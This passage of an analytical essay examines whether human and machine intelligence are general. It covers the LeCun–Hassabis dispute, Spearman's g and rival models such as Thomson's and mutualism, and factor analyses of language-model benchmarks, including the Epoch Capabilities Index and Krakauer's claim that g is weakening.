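The disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people's feeling of being general is an illusion. He said, for example, that people "suck" at chess because they can't search through enough moves or hold them in memory.

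Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so it could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

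Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that people define generality by what people can do and then congratulate themselves on having it. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can run a far stronger program. Other animals do things that people can't, such as finding their way by echoes. People don't notice most of their blind spots because they can hardly imagine the tasks involved. LeCun made the same point that month at a summit in India and added route planning and solving equations to the list of human weaknesses, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

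Goldfeder and his co-authors also answer Hassabis. They deny mixing up the two ideas, since they think people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn any computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention allow it to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The fraction is tiny, but it matters less than it seems to. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for turning them into a yes or a no, a number with 309 digits. Fewer than one in 16 million of these rules can be described in less than 1,000 bits. Nearly all the others are close to patternless tables of answers, which nobody could memorise and hardly anybody would want to. The paper's proposal leaves out useless tasks, so its argument can't rest much on how many useless tasks people fail at.

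The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call human ability. LeCun's side, which calls it specialised, agrees that people have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the tasks they evolved to address. Hassabis, who calls it general, agrees that no finite system is equally good at everything.

The Carlsen example also conflates skill at chess with generality, which is how many different things somebody can learn. Carlsen learned chess from nothing and could have learned Portuguese or bookkeeping instead, neither of which the program that beats him can learn.

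A factual disagreement remains about useful tasks that people can't master at any speed. Some such tasks exist, since nobody can predict the shape of a large protein by thinking about it or play chess as well as a modern engine. But people built AlphaFold and the chess engines. Human reach is very wide if tools count as part of human ability, as Hassabis's remark about the 747 implies, but LeCun has a better case if only the unaided brain counts. A comparison with machines has to apply the same rule about tools to both sides.

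Goldfeder and his co-authors would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, but speed alone doesn't account for what the system knew at the start. A machine whose makers had installed the answers to the customs form would appear to learn it instantly. The authors also object to benchmarks based on human performance, though their definition still relies on the tasks people can do, and they don't say how to decide which tasks are useful.

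The proposal favours specialised systems, which engineers would combine where necessary. But by the measure it recommends, the office's three machines score nothing, because none of them ever learns anything new, and adding a thousand more like them wouldn't raise the score. LeCun has since put the point more strongly. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, from May 2026, he holds that intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and skills are no evidence of it. Hassabis and LeCun disagree about whether to call people general, but on LeCun's criterion people aren't intelligent because of a fixed list of skills, however long.

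### More with less

The second dispute is about what human skill consists of. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that intelligence means doing "more with less", by which they mean explaining many things with a few ideas. For example, an engineer can describe water by its pressure and flow without following every molecule. Another example is the inverse square law, which states that doubling the distance from a source reduces the effect to a quarter. The same law describes gravity, electric force and light, so understanding it in one field helps in the others.

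A calculator contains many efficient procedures but can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and his co-authors say that a gifted mathematician is clearly not a vast collection of calculators, and is usually rather poor at calculation. They call adding skill to skill "more with more", and in 2025 they doubted that large language models did more than this.

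Kilov replies that most human experts do "more with more" too. His best-known evidence is an experiment that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Subjects had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. The subjects had first read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army and sending small groups along different roads. In Kilov's account, when the story was part of a memory task and nobody said it was relevant, 3 of 15 people (20%) found the solution. In another version without a hint, 35 to 43% did. When the experimenters told people to use the story, all of them succeeded in one experiment, and 76% gave a full or partial solution in another.

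Kilov reads the research as showing that experts do little better than other people outside familiar conditions. Surgeons' years of experience and number of keyhole operations didn't predict how well they did on a virtual-reality simulator of such surgery; only earlier practice on that simulator did. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge arbitrarily, stronger players had more trouble adjusting than weaker ones.

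The bridge result is awkward for Legg and Hutter, who use a similar example to show how people differ from machines. They say that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Their claim and the bridge result could both be true, because a rule change may hurt a champion's play more than a beginner's and still leave the champion playing well.

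Kilov's evidence varies in strength. With only 15 people, a result of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. The surgical studies are harder to interpret than he suggests, because he also cites a finding that simulator scores are poor predictors of performance on patients. If so, surgeons may do badly on simulators because simulators aren't much like surgery. The chess results are more convincing, since they show fairly directly that a master's memory relies on familiar patterns.

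The hints in Gick and Holyoak's experiments also deserve more attention than Kilov gives them. The subjects rarely noticed that the story applied, but most could use it after a one-sentence hint, without retraining. Krakauer and his co-authors describe a more striking case, in which monkeys and people both learn two sets of paired symbols by trial and error, and their brains come to represent which set is in force. People can reach the same state in minutes if someone explains the task in words, which doesn't work with monkeys.

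Kilov accepts that real transfer happens, and gives the inverse square law as an example, but he claims it is rare. He argues that an expert who seems flexible has usually met a great many cases. He concludes that if we call such experts intelligent, then to be consistent we must also call his archipelago of machines intelligent.

### Where new experts come from

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Kilov compares finished experts with finished machines. A surgeon may be unable to diagnose a heart complaint or write a newspaper article, but twenty years earlier the same person couldn't operate either. That person could have learned law instead, and may still learn to sail. Kilov's own account of expertise depends on this ability to learn, since experts have to accumulate their patterns somehow. His archipelago of specialised machines contains the patterns but has no means of accumulating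 them, so someone outside it has to build another machine whenever a new kind of task appears.

Chollet had already explained why we judge people and machines differently here. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been able to learn it, and could presumably have learned other things. Skill at chess is therefore evidence of a broader ability in a person, but not in a chess program, because its programmers did the learning. The program is the result of their intelligence, much as a written proof is the result of a mathematician's. So we can consistently call a narrow human expert intelligent without saying the same of a narrow machine with equal skill.

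Kilov considers where new ideas come from, though he doesn't connect this with the growth of the archipelago. He favours a theory on which creative people produce many half-blind attempts and keep the few that work, so a successful scientist may have had more luck than insight. He writes that if ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, about ten will get fifteen heads or more. The right number is about two hundred, which helps his case because impressive runs of luck are more common than he thinks. But even on this theory, something has to produce the attempts and pick out the good ones, and a collection of fixed specialists does neither.

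A collection of specialised machines could adapt to new tasks as well as cover known ones if it included a machine that makes specialists. This machine would detect when no existing specialist could do a task, gather examples, then train and test a new module. Kilov's argument doesn't rule this out. But the added machine couldn't be narrow in the way the others are, because it would have to deal with customs forms one week and retinal scans the next. The generality of the whole collection would depend largely on how wide a range of tasks this machine could learn to handle.

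Another reply is that a large language model is already an archipelago, as Kilov suggests, made up of countless patterns inside one network. That may be so, but such a model can also attempt an unfamiliar task from written instructions. Its success would show that narrow parts can produce general behaviour when training has joined them together, but not that separate machines do so.

### Modules and societies

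Psychologists have argued for decades over whether the mind itself consists of specialised parts. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that vision and the understanding of speech rely on modules, which are fast, automatic and unable to draw on the rest of what a person knows. For example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor thought that reasoning and forming beliefs did not work this way, because anything a person knows might be relevant to them.

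The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby held that reasoning, too, relies on many special-purpose mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced. One of their arguments comes from a puzzle about testing an "if–then" rule. Most people fail it when the rule is about letters and numbers on cards, but do well when a rule of the same form is used to catch someone breaking a social agreement, such as by drinking under age. Cosmides and Tooby attributed the difference to a mechanism for detecting cheats. Critics have replied that the two versions differ in more than their subject, so the experiment may not isolate any such mechanism.

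Chollet argues that people are born with some specialised mental equipment but acquire most of their skills during their lives. He rejects both the view that the mind is a set of fixed programs and the view that it is a blank slate. Playing chess, reading and filling in customs forms are too recent for evolution to have produced a module for each. Any modules people have must therefore work together well enough to be reused for purposes they didn't evolve for.

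Fodor's version is more useful for understanding collections of machines. The speech machine and the page machine in the office are much like his modules, since each handles only one kind of input. The manager who works out how to use them together does what Fodor left to the rest of the mind. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right that specialised mechanisms do this too, those mechanisms are already connected in a single brain.

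Much of the breadth that people take pride in belongs to groups rather than to any single brain. No individual invented science or could build a 747 alone, so Hassabis's examples are achievements of societies over many generations. Chollet notes that people become more general when they pool their abilities over time or use external aids, though he thinks the gain is gradual and never amounts to universality. Krakauer and his co-authors stress how little it takes for people to pass on what they know. A teacher can convey a piece of mathematics with a few drawings and symbols.

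A society is a better model for Kilov's archipelago than a person is. Surgeons can't do accountants' work, and most people know little about most of what their society can do. If a society has a thousand trades and each person learns three in a lifetime, each person covers only 0.3% of them and is about as narrow as a specialised machine. But when one trade dies out and another appears, some of the people who lost their work can learn the new one, whereas a chess engine that is no longer needed can't retrain as a translator. A child born that year could also grow up to practise nearly any of the thousand trades.

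## Whether human intelligence is one quantity

A child who could grow up to practise any of a thousand trades has general ability in the everyday sense. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to a pattern in test scores, in which people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Some psychologists think this pattern shows that the mind has one all-purpose ability, which a collection of separate skills would presumably lack. Others think many separate abilities could produce the same pattern.

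### Spearman's schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's school results with simple tests of their senses. At one preparatory school with 33 boys, he collected their rankings in four subjects and measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear. He also had a music ranking for the 22 who took lessons, and used only those 22 for the pitch figures. The table shows the correlation between each pair of measures, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

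| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

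The correlations between the tests are all positive, so people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on the others too. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. Performance in music even correlated more strongly with performance in classics than with the ability to tell two notes apart.

Spearman explained the correlations between subjects by proposing that every subject draws on one common factor and on a factor of its own. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their correlations with the common factor. For example, if classics correlates with the common factor at 0.9 and music at 0.7, classics and music correlate at 0.63. He did not say what the common factor was, allowed that it might be a group of functions, and wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted his explanation as a general principle.

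Spearman was right to be cautious, because with only 22 boys, a measured correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.33 to 0.85. His corrections for measurement error were also very large. At a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated with tests of their senses at 0.38 on average. After correction, Spearman concluded that what the ratings had in common correlated at 1.00 with what the sensory tests had in common, and that the two were therefore the same thing. One of his formulas had given 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation.

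Larger studies later refuted the strict version of the theory by showing that some tests correlate with each other more than a single common factor can explain, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). But the positive manifold has survived. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found positive correlations in all of them, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021).

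### How one number summarises several tests

The general factor, or *g*, is a single statistical dimension that summarises the positive manifold. Researchers often calculate it as the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the largest share of the differences between the people tested.

Suppose that a large group takes three tests, and that each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, variance being a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. The analyst looks for weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. The variance of the sum is

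1 + 2 × 0.5 × (w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃).

The variance is largest when the weights are equal, at 1/√3 or about 0.58 each. The bracket then equals 1, and the variance is 1 + 2(0.5) = 2, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. The total variance is 3, so this one dimension accounts for 67% of it. The other two dimensions account for 0.5 each, or about 17%.

The percentage would be 33% even for three unrelated tests, because the largest dimension always accounts for at least an equal share of the variance. For Spearman's six measures, the same calculation gives about 68%, whereas six unrelated measures would give 17%.

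A dimension like this can be a useful summary without corresponding to any single thing. Shalizi applies the method to ten attributes of cars, such as price, weight, length and horsepower. The leading dimension roughly measures a car's size and rises with nearly every attribute except fuel economy, but no single component of the car produces this whole pattern.

When all the correlations are positive, the mathematics guarantees a leading dimension with only positive weights. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked *g* as a necessary product of the statistical method, a criticism that Deary and colleagues call incorrect. Both sides are partly right, because the method must find *g* once the correlations are positive, but it does not make them positive. Abilities could have been unrelated, or could have traded off as weight and fuel economy do in cars.

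Test designers may have strengthened the pattern. Shalizi objects that they tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman found the pattern in school subjects before intelligence tests existed.

### The same correlations without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, using dice, that many independent causes can produce Spearman's pattern. A version with coins makes the arithmetic easier. Each person tosses a coin for each of a thousand small mental abilities and has the ability if the coin lands heads, so having one ability makes no other more likely. Each test draws on a random 500 of the thousand, and a person's score is how many of those 500 they have.

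Two such tests will share about 250 abilities. Their correlation is the number shared divided by the number each test uses, 250/500 = 0.5. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the expected correlation as √(p₁p₂) for tests that draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the abilities. Three tests that each use half of the abilities therefore give the same table of correlations as before, and one dimension again accounts for 67% of the variance.

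This example includes no general ability. About 125 of the thousand abilities are, by chance, used in all three tests, but with ten tests only about one would be used in all of them, and the correlations would still be 0.5.

Shalizi simulated a larger version with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In one run, a single factor described 48% of the variance (the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%), and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough. Real intelligence test scores fail that check, so the simulated scores look more like the product of one general factor than real scores do. Shalizi offers the simulation as proof that the usual evidence for a single cause can appear without one, not as a realistic model of the mind.

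Tredoux replies that Thomson has merely divided *g* into smaller pieces. Each small ability can contribute to any test that draws on it, so each is itself a small piece of general ability. The model also doesn't explain how a mind would divide a problem among hundreds of abilities and combine the partial answers.

The abilities Thomson proposed are numerous and independent, but they aren't specialised in the way a chess engine is. A new test would draw on about half of them, whereas none of the office's three machines can help with a new customs form. So even if Thomson is right, the mind would be a collection of reusable parts rather than separate experts, and something would still have to coordinate them.

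### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism. Its mathematics comes from ecology, where species can benefit from one another's growth. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to reason, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe the growth of each ability with the equation

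dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j.

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i.
- aᵢ is how fast it grows.
- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives: xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

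Suppose
 there are three abilities, vocabulary, reasoning and memory, and every M is 0.2. A child whose limits are all 60 reaches 100 in each ability, because 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 100. An otherwise identical child with a limit of 69 for vocabulary reaches 110 in vocabulary and 102.5 in each of the others. Across many children whose three limits vary independently and by similar amounts, the finished abilities correlate at 0.5. This gives the same table of correlations as the three tests, although the abilities had no common cause at the start.

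Mutualism needs only fairly weak links between abilities, and some can even be negative. This suits the theory because learning one skill often does little for another, as Kilov also stressed. Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is stable from about the age of three, whereas mutualism should make abilities correlate more strongly as children grow. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong.

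Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. They divide mental processes into specific ones, such as those for handling words or shapes, and executive ones, which control attention and keep information in mind. Most tests need some of the executive processes, while only some need any given specific process. The executive processes can also act as a bottleneck, so somebody who loses track of the steps in a puzzle about shapes will fail it however good their spatial imagination is. In this theory, very different kinds of test correlate because they share bottlenecks, even though there are several distinct executive processes.

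Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary found Thomson's and Spearman's models statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Each explanation may also be partly true. Van der Maas and colleagues combine mutualism with overlap between tests, and allow some abilities, such as working memory, to have more influence than others.

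### Thermometers and price indexes

On one view, *g* is a real property of a person that causes high or low scores, as temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers to rise and fall together. On another, it is an index calculated from the scores, much as a price index summarises prices that tend to move together but doesn't make bread or rent more expensive. van der Maas and colleagues use a similar contrast to separate the two views. David Krakauer, who co-wrote the "more with less" argument, calls the cause "psychological *g*" and the summary "psychometric *g*" in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

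The evidence for psychometric *g* is very strong. Krakauer reports that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores. *g* depends surprisingly little on which tests people take. In *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004), 436 adults took three sets of tests, 42 in all, which different groups of psychologists had designed around different ideas of intelligence. The general factors from the three sets correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five sets of tests and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving a set of just four very similar puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77.

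These results refute the suspicion that every set of tests has its own arbitrary *g*, but they don't favour a single cause, because Thomson's model predicts them too. If two sets of 14 tests each draw on the thousand coins, their total scores correlate at about 0.93. The correlation rises to about 1 after correcting for what is peculiar to each test, as the method of Johnson and colleagues does.

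Test scores also predict outcomes in school, work and health. Deary and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence at about 11 and national examination results at 16, and moderate correlations with how well people learn and perform their jobs. An advantage of 15 IQ points in youth is associated with a 20 to 25% lower risk of various illnesses and of death over the following decades. This evidence shows that *g* is useful, but it doesn't establish what *g* is, because an index can also predict well.

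Genetic evidence looks more promising because it concerns causes. Across seven tests, a general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic differences, ranging from 9% for one test to 95% for another. But Shalizi points out that if many small abilities are heritable, any weighted sum of them will be too. Deary and colleagues, who take *g* seriously, accept that nobody knows what causes it.

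### Several abilities or a hierarchy

In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred to describe intelligence as several "primary" abilities, such as verbal, numerical and spatial ability, rather than one general factor. Both descriptions can fit the same correlations between test scores, because an analyst can describe those correlations along different axes. But Thurstone's abilities also correlate with one another, and analysing those correlations produces a general factor again.

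Howard Gardner proposed in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. Some evidence from brain damage supports the idea of separate abilities, because an injury can destroy one ability and leave others almost intact. But abilities that can fail separately may still correlate among healthy people, as music did with other abilities in Spearman's table. Spearman also remarked that the best musician in the school was far from being one of its best scholars, though a correlation of 0.63 allows for many such cases. Gardner's case is stronger for dancing or dealing with people, which ordinary intelligence tests hardly measure.

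Robert Sternberg similarly complained in 1985 that intelligence tests reward analytical thinking and neglect creative and practical thinking. Linda Gottfredson replied in 2003 that the evidence for a separate practical intelligence was weak. Even so, Deary and colleagues agree that the tests miss many of the mental differences between people.

Many psychologists now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as spelling or recognising a rotated shape. The middle level groups related narrow abilities into broad ones, including memory, processing speed, visual processing, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The top level is the general factor, *g*, which is included because the broad abilities also correlate with one another. *A Definition of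 AGI* takes its list of abilities from this model.

Ageing is a good reason to keep the middle level. Average scores for vocabulary and general knowledge stay fairly stable into old age, while those for speed and abstract reasoning fall from early or middle adulthood. A single number would hide this difference. But the division into fluid and crystallised ability has problems. Its originators expected genes to influence fluid ability more, and according to Johnson and Bouchard (2005), studies have repeatedly contradicted that prediction. John Horn, after whom the model is partly named, rejected *g* altogether. He expected different sets of tests to produce different general factors, but Johnson and colleagues found that they did not.

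### What *g* does not count

All these results concern differences between people. If better teaching raised every child's mark in every subject by 20 points, the children could do much more, but the correlations and the share of variance that *g* accounts for would stay the same. Nearly everyone can follow a conversation or find the way to the kitchen, so these abilities hardly affect *g*, but a machine without them would have obvious gaps. Krakauer, who applies the same statistics to language models, notes that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, "not simply the number of abilities".

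The office's three machines together cover all four tasks on the list, but their scores have no positive manifold. Scores for transcription and chess correlate at about −0.6, because the best machine at each task scores nothing at the other. If every machine were mediocre at everything, small differences in overall quality could produce a strong general factor even though the collection covered none of the tasks.

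Because *g* summarises differences between people, it can't explain an ability that everyone shares. A difference in *g* can help a manager predict which of two employees will learn a customs form sooner, but it can't explain why both are able to learn it. Finding a single cause of *g* would therefore not show that a collection of specialised machines must fall short of human generality, nor would confirming Thomson's model show that it can match it.

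## Whether machine capability is one quantity

Psychologists find *g* by giving the same tests to many people. Researchers have now applied this method to AI by giving the same benchmarks to many language models. They also find a positive manifold, meaning that scores on different benchmarks correlate positively, and the correlations are usually stronger than in people. But a collection of machines, such as the office's three, can cover every task on a list without showing this pattern.

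### Full coverage without a general factor

Suppose that k machines take k tests, and that each machine scores 1 on its own test and 0 on all the others. The mean score on any test is 1/k, and the variance is 1/k − 1/k² = (k − 1)/k². No machine scores on two different tests, so the product of its scores on them is always 0, and the covariance of the two tests is 0 − (1/k × 1/k) = −1/k². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

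r = −1/(k − 1).

With four machines, every pair of tests correlates at −0.33. With a thousand, the correlation is −0.001. All the machines have the same total score, so the sum of the tests, which in people comes close to *g*, doesn't vary. With k machines, the variance is spread equally over k − 1 components, so it takes 999 dimensions to describe a thousand perfect specialists, even though together they cover all thousand tests.

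A factor study can't show whether a collection of machines is general, since machines that are mediocre at every task can still show a strong common factor. It may help show whether skill at one task tends to bring skill at others. If it does, a developer who improves a model at some tasks also improves it at others without extra work, while a maker of separate specialists has to develop each one.

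### The general factor in language models

The best-known study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The published version uses scores from March 2024 for 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac reduced the sample to 591 distinct models. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave much the same results.

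The models took 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. The correlations between test scores were all positive and averaged 0.73, whereas the usual average in people is 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give for people.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds of questions per test and measure their ability with little error. The average correlation on the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. None measured spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests were nearly identical in what they measured, correlating with one another at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four broad abilities below the general factor, but their model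 of four abilities did not give a sensible solution. They ended up with the general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading.

They call the main factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have learned from their training data. They avoid the term AGI, although Gignac had earlier proposed using it for the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different tests. By that proposal a group of weak models could have general intelligence, since people at every level of ability show the same pattern.

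Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with 156 newer models and 10 harder benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

Ten models also took tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on the standard benchmarks. With ten models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so it doesn't establish that the ability is separate. The comparison with people is more informative. People got about 81% of the picture items right in an earlier study and 43 to 44% of the text items in a small pilot, while the models generally did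 better with text. Benchmarks made up mostly of text would miss this difference.

A broader set of benchmarks gives a similar overall result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, although another paragraph on the same page swaps these two figures. If the categories drew on unrelated abilities, the correlation between them would be close to zero.

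These correlations depend heavily on which models a study includes. If children aged 5 to 15 took vocabulary, arithmetic and running tests, their scores on all three would correlate, mainly because older children do better at all of them. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect when a benchmark includes both GPT-2, from 2019, and models from 2025, because almost any test will rank models so far apart in the same order.

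Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. In Kearns's analysis of 19 sets of reasoning problems, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained, and size accounted for about 47% of the variation between models on that factor. But adjusting the scores for size reduced the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size leaves much of the positive manifold unexplained.

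Kearns then proposed a model of the scores that takes size into account, in which the dominant factor split into two, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. The factor split in almost the same way, into 41% and 37%, when Kearns ignored size and put the scores on a different scale, so the first split doesn't show that the single factor merely reflected size. How dominant a general factor looks can therefore depend on the scale used for the scores.

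### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common pattern into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years as the best models approach full marks, so old and new models have often taken few of the same tests. The index links them through models that have taken both an older test and a newer one. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks in this way, using the formula

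score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit below scores 27%, and a model two units above scores 88%. The calculation also works in reverse, from scores to α(C − D). In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on a set of much harder ones. Those scores give values of about 1.27 and −1.45. If α were 1 for both benchmarks, the second would be about 2.7 units harder than the first. A computer estimates C for every model, and D and α for every benchmark,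 by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

The formula does not determine the zero point or the size of the units, so Epoch AI sets them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, much as an IQ of 100 means only that someone is average.

As long as the slopes are positive, the formula also implies that a more capable model will do better on every benchmark. This is roughly true of language models, which is why the index works, but it is false of specialists. If one machine wins at chess and another at translation, no values of C can reproduce both results. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low score despite being very capable in their own domain. A chess engine wouldn't get a score, because the index requires results on at least four benchmarks.

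### Whether the factor is weakening

Studies disagree about how many factors underlie machine capability. The *ADELE technical blog* lists one study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), one that found two, and one that found a single factor. It says they disagree partly because the population of models keeps changing. Krakauer tries to measure that change in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

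The data cover 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from late 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores are missing. Across the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations are positive, and they average 0.82. The main analysis uses five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Only 19 models have scores on all five. The first principal component of these scores accounts for 90% of the variance.

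Much of this reflects progress over time, as with the children of different ages. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below it. All the correlations stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date tends to be unusually good at science and programming too.

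Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately. Leaving out the science benchmark made more models available.

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
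| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

In Krakauer's account, the factor was strongest when developers all followed the same recipe of larger networks and more text, and it weakened as they started to do different things, such as training models specially for code or building "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The title's "fall" refers to the decline from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the share drops further in the last period, to 64%.

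The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small to test. The decline from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is more credible, but it compares one group of seven models with another. It may also partly reflect outdated benchmarks, because once most models score close to 100%, the remaining differences are largely noise and correlate less.

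There is hardly any decline when all the models up to a given date are analysed together. On four benchmarks, the first component stays above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Krakauer explains that the large differences between old and new models hide the smaller changes among recent ones. That is reasonable, but it means the fall is visible only in the small samples. A second component also doesn't pass a statistical test in any of the analyses with enough models to run one.

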